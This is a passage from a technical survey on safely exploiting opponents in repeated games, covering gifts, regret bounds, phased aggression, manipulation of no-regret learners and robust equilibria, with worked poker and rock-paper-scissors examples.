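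In tests on Leduc and Flop Hold'em, OX-Search was less exploitable than the blueprint at every level of model error. A search version of the restricted Nash response became more exploitable as the errors grew. OX-Search won more than its rivals in Flop Hold'em. In Leduc, it won about as much as Safe Exploitation Search, but restricted responses won more when the model was nearly right. All the opponents played close to equilibrium, and the average win or loss was no more than about 0.02 big blinds a hand. The tests therefore don't show how much OX-Search would win from a player as weak as A60.

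Epsilon-safety allows a limit on exploitability above zero, and Ge and colleagues are right that a limit of zero makes little sense for an agent that starts above it. The strategy in their rock-paper-scissors example is 0.25-safe, but playing rock 7/12, paper 1/12 and scissors 1/3 of the time is just as safe and wins 0.5 a round from the scissors player, twice as much as theirs. The practical advantage of adaptation safety is that the agent only has to compare its new strategy with its old one. It doesn't need to know the value of the game or its own exploitability, neither of which can be computed exactly in a large game.

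The drawback is that the guarantee is weak when the blueprint is easy to exploit. In tests, Lisý and Bowling won more than three big blinds a hand from leading no-limit programs. If one of these programs were the blueprint, an exploiting strategy that could lose just as much would still count as adaptation safe.

Two strategies with the same exploitability may also carry different risks in practice. The original blueprint in the example loses to scissors and breaks even against paper, but after the change the player loses 0.25 a round to paper. An opponent who threw scissors on purpose to cause that change knows where the new weakness is, whereas opponents might not have noticed the blueprint's weakness for years.

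The argument is also weaker when the blueprint is better. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, adaptation safety would allow only equilibrium strategies. In Ganzfried's Kuhn poker experiment, the best of these earned less than a third as much as a best response. An agent with a good blueprint and a reliable model may do better by letting its exploitability exceed the blueprint's by a small, explicit $\varepsilon$.

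## Exploiting an opponent safely over many rounds

An agent that accepts an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ in every round may lose that much each time, and even 0.05 a round adds up to 50 over 1,000 rounds. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that once the opponent has made certain kinds of mistake, an agent in a repeated zero-sum game can depart from equilibrium and still expect at least the value of the game overall, whatever the opponent does next. This disproved their earlier conjecture that such safe exploitation was impossible, which Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

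### Gifts

An opponent's strategy $y$ is a gift if the agent has an equilibrium strategy $x^*$ that earns more than the value of the game against it:

$$u(x^*,y) > v.$$

In other words, $y$ is not a best response to $x^*$. Calling a bet with the jack in Kuhn poker is a gift, because the jack is the lowest card and cannot win. An equilibrium player who sometimes bets wins the extra dollar without risk.

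Ordinary rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts. The only equilibrium strategy is to mix the three throws evenly, which earns exactly 0 on average against every opponent, and the agent can't safely play anything else. The first time it departs from the even mix, an opponent who expects the departure can win on average in that round and then mix evenly for the rest of the match, which leaves the agent's expected total below zero. The agent therefore can't safely exploit even an opponent who always throws rock.

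### Risking only what has been won

When gifts do exist, the agent can keep a running total $k$ of what it has won in expectation beyond the value of the game. The total starts at zero. In each round, the agent may play any strategy whose exploitability is at most $k$, and it chooses the one that earns most against its opponent model. If it plays $x_t$ and the opponent makes move $a_t$, the new total is

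$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t,a_t) - v.$$

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option, throwing late, which costs it a third of a point whatever the agent throws. This option is dominated: mixing the three normal moves evenly would always do better. The value of the game is still 0, and a late throw is a gift of one third. The agent believes, as before, that the opponent's normal throws are half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. A match might begin like this:

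| Round | Total before | Agent's strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Opponent's move | Agent's expected payoff | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Late | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | Rock | 2/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Paper | 0 | 0 |

After the gift, the agent can exploit the bias toward rock, which it could not do before. The scissors in round 4 reduce its total to zero, and it returns to the even mix until the next gift. If the belief is correct, a single late throw has a one-in-four chance of starting a run in which the total never returns to zero. In such a run, the agent plays paper every round and earns the full 0.25.

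The proof that the rule is safe has two steps. First, the total never becomes negative, because a strategy with exploitability of at most $k_t$ earns at least $v-k_t$ against any move. Second, adding up the changes over $T$ rounds gives

$$k_{T+1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t,a_t) - Tv \ge 0,$$

so the agent's expected payoff is at least $v$ a round over the whole match.

The agent has to count expected winnings instead of actual ones. Suppose it plays the even mix against an opponent who always throws scissors. Whenever it wins the first round by luck, it risks that point by throwing paper in the second; otherwise it keeps to the even mix. It breaks even on average in the first round, but one time in three it goes on to lose a point in the second, so its expected result over the two rounds is −1/3.

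Keeping the running total is harder in poker, because the agent sees only what the opponent did with the cards the opponent held. Jeary and Turrini describe a cautious solution for games in which both players show their cards at the end of every hand. The agent assumes that in every situation that did not arise, the opponent would have played whatever hurt the agent most. The total may then be too low, but on average it won't be too high.

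In real poker, folded cards stay hidden. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) handles this case by setting a fixed limit on how far the agent's worst-case payoff may fall below that of its starting strategy. The limit applies to every strategy the agent plays, including those it uses only to gather information. A wrong opponent model or an uninformative probe can therefore reduce the agent's profits without weakening the guarantee.

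An agent that wants to exploit a habitual rock-thrower without waiting for gifts must accept some expected loss. McCracken and Bowling's 2004 method kept a similar running total but added a small allowance each round, such as $1/t$ in round $t$. With those allowances, the agent could fall about 7.5 behind over 1,000 rounds. The possible loss per round shrinks toward zero as the match goes on, but Jeary and Turrini object that this makes the method safe only in an infinitely long game. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) achieves something similar with essentially no expected risk by combining minimax play with regret-based learning, covered in the next section.

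### Results in small poker games

Ganzfried and Sandholm developed three versions of their approach and tested them in Kuhn poker. One risks its winnings every hand, as above. Another plays equilibrium until its winnings cover the possible loss from a full best response to its model. The third saves its winnings and exploits the opponent only near the end of the match.

Jeary and Turrini ran adapted versions of all three in a larger form of Kuhn poker with four bet sizes. They used the same four types of opponent as the 2015 study. The random opponent chose each available action with equal probability. The near-equilibrium opponent changed equilibrium probabilities by up to 0.2 at each decision. The switching opponent played randomly for 100 hands, then played a best response to the agent for the remaining 900. The equilibrium opponent played equilibrium throughout. The table shows the agent's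 average winnings per hand when it started from an almost exact equilibrium strategy. The agent always moved first, which is a disadvantage, so the value of the game to it was −0.056.

| Agent's method | Random | Near-equilibrium | Switching | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium throughout | 0.239 | −0.027 | −0.018 | −0.056 |
| Save winnings for the end | 0.321 | −0.027 | −0.029 | −0.056 |
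| Full best response when affordable | 0.445 | −0.018 | −0.007 | −0.055 |
| Risk winnings every hand | 0.583 | −0.010 | 0.002 | −0.056 |

Risking winnings on every hand earned more than twice as much as equilibrium play against the random opponent, and still came out ahead against the one that turned hostile after 100 hands. Saving winnings to risk at the end did worse than equilibrium play against that second opponent, probably because the opponent had stopped making mistakes by the time the agent tried to exploit them. Ganzfried and Sandholm's version of this saving strategy had the same weakness.

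The gains depend heavily on how many gifts the opponent gives. In another version of the game, with six cards and one bet size, risking winnings every hand improved on equilibrium play by 0.129 a hand against the random opponent but only 0.002 against the near-equilibrium one. To risk winnings every hand, the agent must also compute an epsilon-safe best response each time. The "when affordable" method needs only an ordinary best response, which takes much less computation in a large game.

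### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for a game like no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini's solution is to replace $v$ in the running total with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent starts from:

$$v' = \min_y u(x_0,y).$$

Jeary and Turrini call an agent prime-safe if its expected payoff is at least $v'$ a round. Ge and colleagues use the same baseline for search within a single hand, but Jeary and Turrini's agent also carries winnings over from one hand to the next.

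The change makes gifts much more common, because the opponent now gives one whenever it fails to punish the agent's own mistake. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent starts with rock 40%, paper 30% and scissors 30%. This strategy loses 0.1 a round to paper, breaks even against rock and wins 0.1 against scissors, so $v'$ is −0.1. Every rock the opponent throws now adds 0.1 to the total and every scissors adds 0.2, although the ordinary game has no gifts.

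This explains why a worse starting strategy could win more in the six-card game. Jeary and Turrini computed some of their starting strategies in games with fewer cards, then translated them to the full game. The crudest, from a three-card game, had a worst case of −0.098 a hand, compared with −0.061 for the nearly exact strategy. But when the agent risked its winnings every hand, it won 0.481 from the random opponent with the crude strategy and only 0.270 with the nearly exact one, because the crude strategy gave it more to risk. An agent with the nearly exact strategy could have had similar freedom by explicitly accepting an expected loss of up to 0.037 a hand.

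With the weaker guarantee, a player loses money to an opponent that fights back. In the game with four bet sizes, a starting strategy computed with only one bet size lost 0.223 a hand to the switching opponent, and exploitation cut the loss to 0.155. The nearly exact equilibrium strategy lost 0.018 without any exploitation, so improving the starting strategy would have helped far more than exploitation did.

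### Planning for every plausible opponent

An agent that is willing to trust statistics can exploit an opponent without gifts. Wang, Boularias and colleagues (2011), in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, replaced the single opponent model with a set of strategies that are consistent with the data. If the opponent has $m$ possible moves and the agent has seen $N$ of its moves, with observed frequencies $\hat q_a$, the set contains every strategy $q$ that satisfies

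$$\sum_a \hat q_a \ln\frac{\hat q_a}{q_a} \le \frac{(m-1)\ln(N+1) - \ln\delta}{N}.$$

The left-hand side measures how far $q$ is from the observed frequencies. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the set contains it with probability at least $1-\delta$. The agent plays the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff over the set. With few observations, the set includes almost every opponent strategy, so the agent plays its security strategy. As data accumulates, the set shrinks and the agent's strategy approaches a best response to the opponent's true strategy.

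This process is slow when the opponent's bias is modest. If the observed rock-paper-scissors throws are exactly 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and $\delta$ is 0.05, the set still includes the even mix for the first 236 rounds. During those rounds, no reply guarantees a profit against every strategy in the set.

Wang and colleagues also compared each new batch of moves with the old data. If the frequencies differed significantly, the agent discarded what it had learned and went back to its security strategy. They tried the method on a table-tennis robot that had to choose a forehand, middle or backhand pose before each serve. The security strategy chose the middle pose 79% of the time and the forehand pose otherwise, which guaranteed a successful return about 46% of the time. Always choosing the forehand pose would succeed 65% of the time against serves to the right, but only 6% against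 serves to the left.

Three volunteers each served more than a hundred balls. One favoured the right, and the robot gradually shifted to the forehand pose. Another deliberately changed sides after about 85 serves. The robot took about 15 more serves to detect the change, but its average over all serves was better than that of any fixed pose. The guarantee doesn't cover such periods because it assumes a fixed opponent. The sample is also very small, and the results are based on a planner's estimates of which serves each pose could have returned.

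### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang treat what the opponent is doing and how much the agent can lose as separate questions. Their method uses statistics to find promising strategies and limits losses by calculating each strategy's exploitability before the agent plays it.

The statistical part has to cope with an agent that checks its data repeatedly. An ordinary 95% confidence interval misses the true frequency 5% of the time if the agent looks once. If it looks at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more looks. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals that all contain the true frequency with 95% probability, however often the agent looks. In Leduc Hold'em, the method works as follows:

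1. The agent groups similar situations, such as holding a king before the shared card appears and facing a raise. There are 12 groups, and it tracks 30 action frequencies across them. It allows each a 1-in-600 chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance is at most 5%.
2. It flags a frequency only if the whole interval is more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
3. It builds a cautious model from the end of each flagged interval that is closest to equilibrium, and assumes equilibrium play elsewhere. Suppose an opponent should raise 10% of the time in some group but has raised in 60% of 150 observations. The interval runs from about 41% to 79%, so the model raises 41% of the time.
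4. It computes restricted Nash responses to this model, trying different values of $p$ up to 0.9.
5. It finds the exact best response to each complete candidate strategy. If the candidate's exploitability is within the budget, the agent can play it; otherwise, the agent discards it and tries a lower $p$.

The agent repeats steps 2 to 5 six times in an 800-hand match. Each time, it rechecks its current value of $p$ against the updated model, then tests at most two higher values.

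The guarantee follows from the last step, and it holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and the model is completely wrong. Li and Huang know the value of the game only approximately, so they must add any error in that value to the budget.

With a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the agent's expected loss could still reach 120 chips over 800 hands, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule allows no expected loss. Using the running total of gifts as the budget would restore their stronger guarantee, but the agent couldn't exploit the opponent until it had received a gift.

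### The Leduc experiments

Li and Huang tested the method with this budget on the 24 Leduc opponents mentioned earlier, playing ten 800-hand matches against each. Half the opponents played equilibrium except for one or two glaring blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The others deviated slightly from equilibrium in every situation. The main comparison was with an agent that played equilibrium, tested any suspected weakness in a tenth of hands, and switched to a full best response only once those test hands had shown a reliable profit. The gains below are measured over the last fifth of each match, in chips per hand above the value of the game.

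| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof | 0.034 | 11 | Not certified |
| Restricted response, always $p=0.5$ | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's full method | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the model half the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |

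The full method gained about six times as much as the cautious agent, which waited for proof before switching. The cautious agent often didn't gather enough evidence to switch but kept paying for its test hands, and it lost money overall to three of the opponents. Simple mixing gained slightly more than the full method, but at nearly 14 times the budget.

Adjusting $p$ during play gained only 8% more than fixing it at 0.5, and the fixed version happened to stay within the budget. The exact check matters because nobody could have known beforehand that 0.5 would stay within it. In a smaller test with six of the opponents, fixing $p$ at 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%.

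Nearly all the profit came from the blunderers. The version with $p$ fixed at 0.5 gained 0.370 a hand from them and 0.017 from the opponents with many small deviations, of whom it exploited only two. The blunderers are useful for testing but not very realistic, because each plays perfectly except for one repeated blunder.

### Bait and punishment

Li and Huang also tested opponents that reacted to the agent. One played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. Against this opponent, the full method lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand. A version with no budget, which always moved to a full best response once it had flagged a deviation, lost an average of 1.25 a hand, and its expected loss in the worst hand was 3.24. Another opponent played a best response in every hand. Against it, the full method lost at most 0.063 in any hand, exactly the calculated exploitability,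 while the version with no budget lost an average of 1.79.

The expected loss stayed within the calculated limit in all 12,000 hands of these tests, allowing for a small numerical error. Because the limit holds by definition, this confirms little more than that the software works. The comparison also favours the full method, because an agent that always switches straight to a full best response is about the easiest kind to trap.

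### The cost of waiting for evidence

Confidence sequences need many observations to confirm a small deviation. Suppose an opponent should take an action 10% of the time but takes it 28% of the time. The whole interval must lie at least ten points above the expected 10%, so it can extend no more than eight points either side of the observed frequency. With Li and Huang's settings, that takes about 860 observations, but an 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 for each group of situations.

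The method exploited more opponents in longer matches. With intervals better suited to large samples, it exploited one of the 12 opponents with small deviations after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks, the corresponding figures were zero, one and four.

Three opponents in the larger game also had blunders worth at least 1.30 chips a hand to a player who knew about them. The agent gained nothing from these blunders in 800 hands because its equilibrium play rarely led to the situation where the opponents made them. It could find such mistakes by taking extra risks, but those risks would use up some of its budget.

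### Where the exact check stops working

Computing a candidate in Leduc took 6.6 seconds, and checking it took three milliseconds. The check is fast wherever a computer can search the whole game, and Rudolph and colleagues' software can measure exploitability in games with millions of information sets. The repeated equilibrium calculations would slow the method down before the check did. In no-limit hold'em, the check is impossible, and local best response cannot replace it because it gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Li and Huang leave the search for a reliable substitute to future work.

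Even an exact check limits only the expected loss. In one version of Leduc, a player can lose 13 chips in a single hand while following a strategy with an exploitability of 0.15. Ordinary equilibrium play also limits only the expected loss. Someone who plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability, expects to break even but will finish at least eight points behind about 18% of the time. A player who cannot withstand a losing streak therefore also needs a limit on the stakes.

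## Learning during play without an opponent model

An agent can also profit from a weak opponent without estimating how the opponent plays. It keeps a running score for each of its own actions and gradually shifts toward those that would have earned most so far. The guarantee concerns regret, which CFR reduces in self-play but which applies equally well against a real opponent. If the agent uses strategy $x_t$ in round $t$ and the opponent makes move $a_t$, the agent's regret after $T$ rounds is

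$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(i,a_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t,a_t).$$

The first sum is what the agent would have earned by playing action $i$ every time against the same moves. With a no-regret method, regret per round shrinks toward zero as the match gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

### Multiplicative weights

The best-known no-regret method, multiplicative weights, starts by giving every action a weight of 1. In each round, the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. It then multiplies the weight of each action $i$ by $e^{\eta u(i,a_t)}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ controls how quickly the agent reacts. Fictitious play instead always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far, so an opponent who tracks the same totals can predict and beat every move.

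If the agent has $m$ actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a short argument limits its regret:

1. The weights add up to $m$ at the start.
2. In each round, their total grows by a factor of at most $e^{\eta u(x_t,a_t) + \eta^2/2}$. It therefore grows quickly only if the agent earns a lot.
3. The final total is at least the weight of the best action, which is $e^{\eta \max_i \sum_t u(i,a_t)}$.
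4. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

The first term accounts for regret from learning slowly, and the second accounts for regret from overreacting. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln m / T}$ balances them and limits regret to $\sqrt{2T\ln m}$.

Over 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the learning rate is about 0.015 and the limit is about 148. Against the opponent who throws rock half the time, always playing paper would earn an average total of 2,500, so the agent earns at least about 2,350 on average. The true figure is closer to 2,425, because the agent needs only about 620 rounds to start playing paper 90% of the time. The totals for always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors add up to zero against any opponent, so the best of them is never negative and the agent's expected loss is at most about 148.

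The guarantee still holds if the opponent changes strategy, but it is less useful then. Suppose the opponent favours rock for 5,000 rounds and then favours scissors just as strongly for another 5,000. The best fixed action over all 10,000 rounds is rock, which would break even in the first half and earn 1,250 in the second. The agent is therefore guaranteed only about 1,100, although switching from paper to rock at the right moment would earn 2,500.

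### Cutting the possible loss to a constant

An equilibrium player risks nothing in expectation, so even a possible loss of 148 may seem too much, and the limit grows with the length of the match. In 2008, Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues introduced a method called phased aggression, which caps the loss at a constant. Let $R$ be an upper limit on the learner's regret, such as 148. One version works as follows:

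1. The agent mixes equilibrium play with the strategy of a no-regret learner, whose share of the mixture starts at $1/R$.
2. It tracks how much more the best fixed action would have earned than the equilibrium strategy since the current phase began.
3. When the difference exceeds $2R$, equilibrium play is clearly costing money. The agent doubles the learner's share, up to a maximum of 1, and starts a new phase with a fresh learner.

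Doubling the learner's share each phase keeps the overall expected loss to at most 1, whatever the phase. In phase $k$ the share is $2^{k-1}/R$, and the learner can fall at most $R$ behind equilibrium play, so the mixture can lose at most $2^{k-1}$. By the end of a completed phase, the best action is more than $2R$ ahead of equilibrium play. The learner is within $R$ of the best action, so it is more than $R$ ahead of equilibrium play, and the mixture has gained at least $2^{k-1}$. An agent in its fifth phase has therefore gained at least $1+2+4+8=15$ from the first four phases and can lose at most 16 in the fifth.

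This protection greatly reduces the agent's winnings in a short match. Against the rock-heavy opponent, each phase lasts about 1,200 rounds, and the learner takes over completely only after about 9,500. The agent wins about 450 in 10,000 rounds, less than a fifth of what multiplicative weights would win alone. In 100,000 rounds, it wins about 17,000, compared with about 24,750 for multiplicative weights alone.

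### When the agent sees only its own payoffs

These methods require the payoff that every action would have earned, but an agent often learns only the result of the action it took, which is called bandit feedback. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Adrian Müller and colleagues adapt phased aggression to this case. Their agent divides the result it observes by the probability of the action it took, and estimates zero for every other action. The result of an action taken a tenth of the time is therefore multiplied by ten, which makes the estimates correct on average.

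The theorem applies when the equilibrium strategy plays every action with probability at least $\delta$. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the agent's expected total payoff is at most 1 below that of equilibrium play. Its regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}/\delta$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win and a loss differ by two points, the expected total loss is at most 2.

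The equilibrium has to meet this condition because the agent must explore. If the safe strategy always took the same action, an agent allowed only a constant loss would almost never try anything else, and so would never learn that another action was better. Tor Lattimore proved in 2015 that regret against some other action must then grow in proportion to $T$. An agent playing an equilibrium that uses every action explores without extra loss. If the equilibrium leaves some actions out, the agent can run the method on the actions that the equilibrium does use, but it then competes only with the best reply that uses those actions.

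Rarely used actions still slow learning down. Müller and colleagues prove that for some safe strategies, any method with a constant loss must have regret of at least about $\sqrt{T/\delta}$ in long matches. When $\delta$ is 1%, this lower bound is about ten times $\sqrt{T}$, while the theorem's upper bound is about a hundred times $\sqrt{T}$.

With the settings used in the proof, the method also adapts very slowly. In the running example, the learner's share would take about 7,100 rounds to double and would still be below 1% after 10,000.

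Exploitation began much sooner in the experiments, which used 1,000-hand matches of Kuhn poker. Müller and colleagues compared their method with equilibrium play and a standard no-regret learner, repeating each match five times. The standard learner lost money to the other two, and neither of those lost to anyone. Against a player who followed equilibrium except for always betting with the jack, equilibrium play won nothing. The standard learner lost money at first and then began to win, while the new method avoided the early losses and later won at about the same rate. Against an opponent who played at random in a fifth of hands, the new method did only slightly better than equilibrium play.

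The previous section showed that an agent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors cannot exploit anyone if its expected loss must be zero. Phased aggression can exploit opponents in this game because it allows a small loss. This is like starting Ganzfried and Sandholm's running total at 1 instead of 0, which lets the agent test a weakness without first receiving a gift. If the test succeeds, the winnings allow a larger one. Phased aggression also guarantees low regret, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's method guarantees safety but not a particular level of profit. However, low regret ensures a large profit only if some fixed strategy would have earned one. An opponent who notices the exploitation can also return to equilibrium play.

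### When the payoffs are unknown

So far the agent has known its equilibrium strategy. If it doesn't know the payoffs, even earning the value of the game is difficult. Nash regret measures how far the agent falls short of that value:

$$R_T^{\text{Nash}} = Tv - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the payoff it receives in round $t$. The obvious approach is to estimate the payoffs and play an equilibrium of the estimated game. Even in some games with two actions each, this can leave Nash regret growing in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The opponent decides which of its own moves the agent gets to see, so it can keep some estimates inaccurate.

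Zhang proved in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (September 2026) that a better method keeps Nash regret over $T$ rounds below $C\,(1+\ln T)^2$ in any finite zero-sum game, where $C$ depends on the game. Increasing $T$ from 10,000 to a million roughly doubles this bound but multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by ten. Earlier work had achieved a similar rate only for games with two actions per player, or for agents that saw noisy payoffs for every combination of actions in every round.

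Zhang's agent assigns the highest possible payoff to any combination of actions it has not yet seen often enough, so it tries promising combinations until it has measured them. Between updates of its estimates, it adjusts its strategy after each opponent move. If an opponent keeps repeating some moves to exploit an estimation error, the agent can exploit the resulting imbalance, and its gains offset the loss from the error.

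The agent must see the opponent's moves as well as its own payoffs, because no method can beat $\sqrt{T}$ regret in general without seeing those moves. It also needs a lot of data. In an unknown game where each player has three actions, an agent using the published settings needs more than 46,000 rounds to replace all nine assumed payoffs with estimates. Low Nash regret only protects the value of the game, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will exploit a weak opponent.

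### Opponents who react

The main objection to regret is that it treats the opponent's moves as fixed. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each earn 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But an opponent playing tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move, so defecting in one round makes the opponent defect in the next.

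Over 10,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 6,000, while one that always defects earns about 2,000. Yet the cooperator has high regret, because defecting against the same 10,000 cooperative moves would have earned more. The defector has no regret, because defecting was the best response to each move the opponent made. This calculation does not account for how tit-for-tat would have responded to a defection, which is by defecting in the next round.

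Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to correct this. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the payoff in round $t$ after the agent has taken actions $a_1$ to $a_t$, including the effect of those actions on the opponent. Policy regret is

$$P_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a,\dots,a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

Policy regret compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned if it had played action $a$ from the start and the opponent had reacted accordingly. Against tit-for-tat, the defector's policy regret is about 4,000 and the cooperator's is zero.

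No method can keep policy regret low against every opponent, because an opponent could punish the agent forever for its first move, and the agent couldn't know in advance which move to avoid. But if the opponent remembers only the last few rounds, the agent can keep policy regret low by repeating each action for a block of rounds and giving its learner the average result. After the first few rounds of a block, the opponent behaves as if the agent had always played that action. Learning is slower with this method, as policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 460 instead of 100 over 10,000 rounds, with blocks of about 22 rounds.

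An agent sometimes can't keep both its ordinary regret and its policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the payoff depends on the agent's current action and its previous two. If the previous two were different, the agent gets 0. If they were the same, it gets 1/2 for repeating the action and 1 for switching. Always repeating earns 1/2 a round, the most any fixed action can earn, but ordinary regret grows by 1/2 a round because switching would have paid 1 in any given round. An agent can avoid ordinary regret only by earning almost nothing, which leaves it with high policy regret.

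The same paper shows that the conflict disappears if both players use no-regret methods that react slowly to recent moves, as multiplicative weights does. This condition excludes tit-for-tat, which depends entirely on the opponent's last move. Policy regret also compares the agent only with fixed actions, so Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues instead compare the agent with strategies that can respond to the history of play. Two tit-for-tat players, who earn 0.6 each per round, have low regret by this measure.

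Keeping this stronger kind of regret low requires assuming that the opponent's memory of distant events fades. It also requires more computation and data. In the prisoner's dilemma, the regret bound for one of their algorithms quadruples with each extra round of memory. In experiments, their methods reached more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs in games such as the stag hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but each risks cooperating alone.

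### Exploiting a learner

An opponent who knows that an agent uses a no-regret method can choose its own strategy accordingly. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare what such an opponent can earn with the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the agent choose a best response. The opponent can earn at least about this much against any no-regret learner by playing the committed strategy until the agent learns to respond to it.

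In some games it can get much more. The table is adapted from their example, with the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| Opponent | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose instead that the opponent plays top for 5,000 rounds and then bottom for 5,000, against a learner using multiplicative weights. After the first half, the learner's running payoff totals are 500 for left, −5,000 for middle and 0 for right. Once the opponent switches to bottom, the total for left drops below the total for right within 500 rounds, but the total for middle doesn't catch up until the end of the match. So the learner plays right for most of the second half, although middle is the best response to bottom.

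With the learning rate from the earlier example, the opponent earns about 7,850 and the learner loses about 29. Always playing middle or right would have earned the learner 0, so its regret is only about 29.

This mistake shows up as swap regret, which measures how much the agent could have gained by replacing each action, wherever it occurred, with another of its choice. Replacing right with middle would have earned the learner about 4,000 more. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner keeps swap regret low, an opponent cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. A known conversion turns any no-regret method into one with low swap regret. An ordinary no-regret learner has the same guarantee if it has only two actions or if the game is zero-sum.

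Even in a zero-sum game, the opponent can turn some of the learner's regret into profit. Against multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors, repeating rock, paper, scissors in order earns a total payoff of about 49 over 10,000 rounds. The learner leans slightly toward moves that beat the opponent's recent ones, and the cycle exploits this. A player who noticed the cycle would win every round, but no fixed action profits from it, so the learner can have low regret without noticing it.

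Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *No Coin Left Behind* that this weakness affects a broad family of no-regret methods. In most randomly generated zero-sum games, an opponent who alternates between two suitable strategies can gain an amount proportional to $\eta T$ over $T$ rounds, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Lowering $\eta$ reduces this gain, but the learner then takes longer to abandon bad actions and loses an amount proportional to $1/\eta$ as a result. The usual learning rate balances the two losses at around $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round still shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows.

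A learner can lose more when the players' interests only partly conflict. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) cites an auction result in which a seller facing a buyer who uses multiplicative weights can capture the full value of the trade. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm finds the best way to exploit a learner in every game. This result gives a learner little protection in practice, since the plan in the table above needed only one switch.

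However, resisting manipulation isn't always in the learner's interest. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points out that in some games both players get higher payoffs if the learner can be manipulated.

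## Robust equilibria when interests only partly conflict

As the plug-design example showed, a security strategy can give up most of the available payoff when interests only partly conflict. It guards against opponents who would hurt themselves just to hurt someone else, and people seldom do that.

Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, illustrate this with a small traffic game. A parent and child are about to cross a street as a driverless car approaches. Dörfler (2026), in a talk also titled *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, gives the payoffs, with the car's first:

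| | Family waits | Family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car maintains speed | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| Car decelerates | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| Car stops | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

The car's security strategy is to stop, and the family's is to wait. If both play safe, neither moves, and the car earns 0 because it has guarded against a family that would walk into a moving car.

Nash equilibrium has the opposite problem. In the car's best equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits. But if the chance that the family crosses anyway is above 1 in 46 (about 2.2%), the car would do better to slow down, which loses only 1 if the family waits and gains 45 if it crosses. In another equilibrium, the car stops and the family crosses, which is disastrous for the family if the car fails to see them. In a third, both sides randomise and the car averages 0. Slowing down while the family waits isn't a Nash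 equilibrium, though it looks like the sensible outcome, because a car that is certain the family will wait gains 1 by keeping its speed.

Several solution concepts lie between these extremes. They differ mainly in what the player is unsure about.

### Small mistakes and uncertain payoffs

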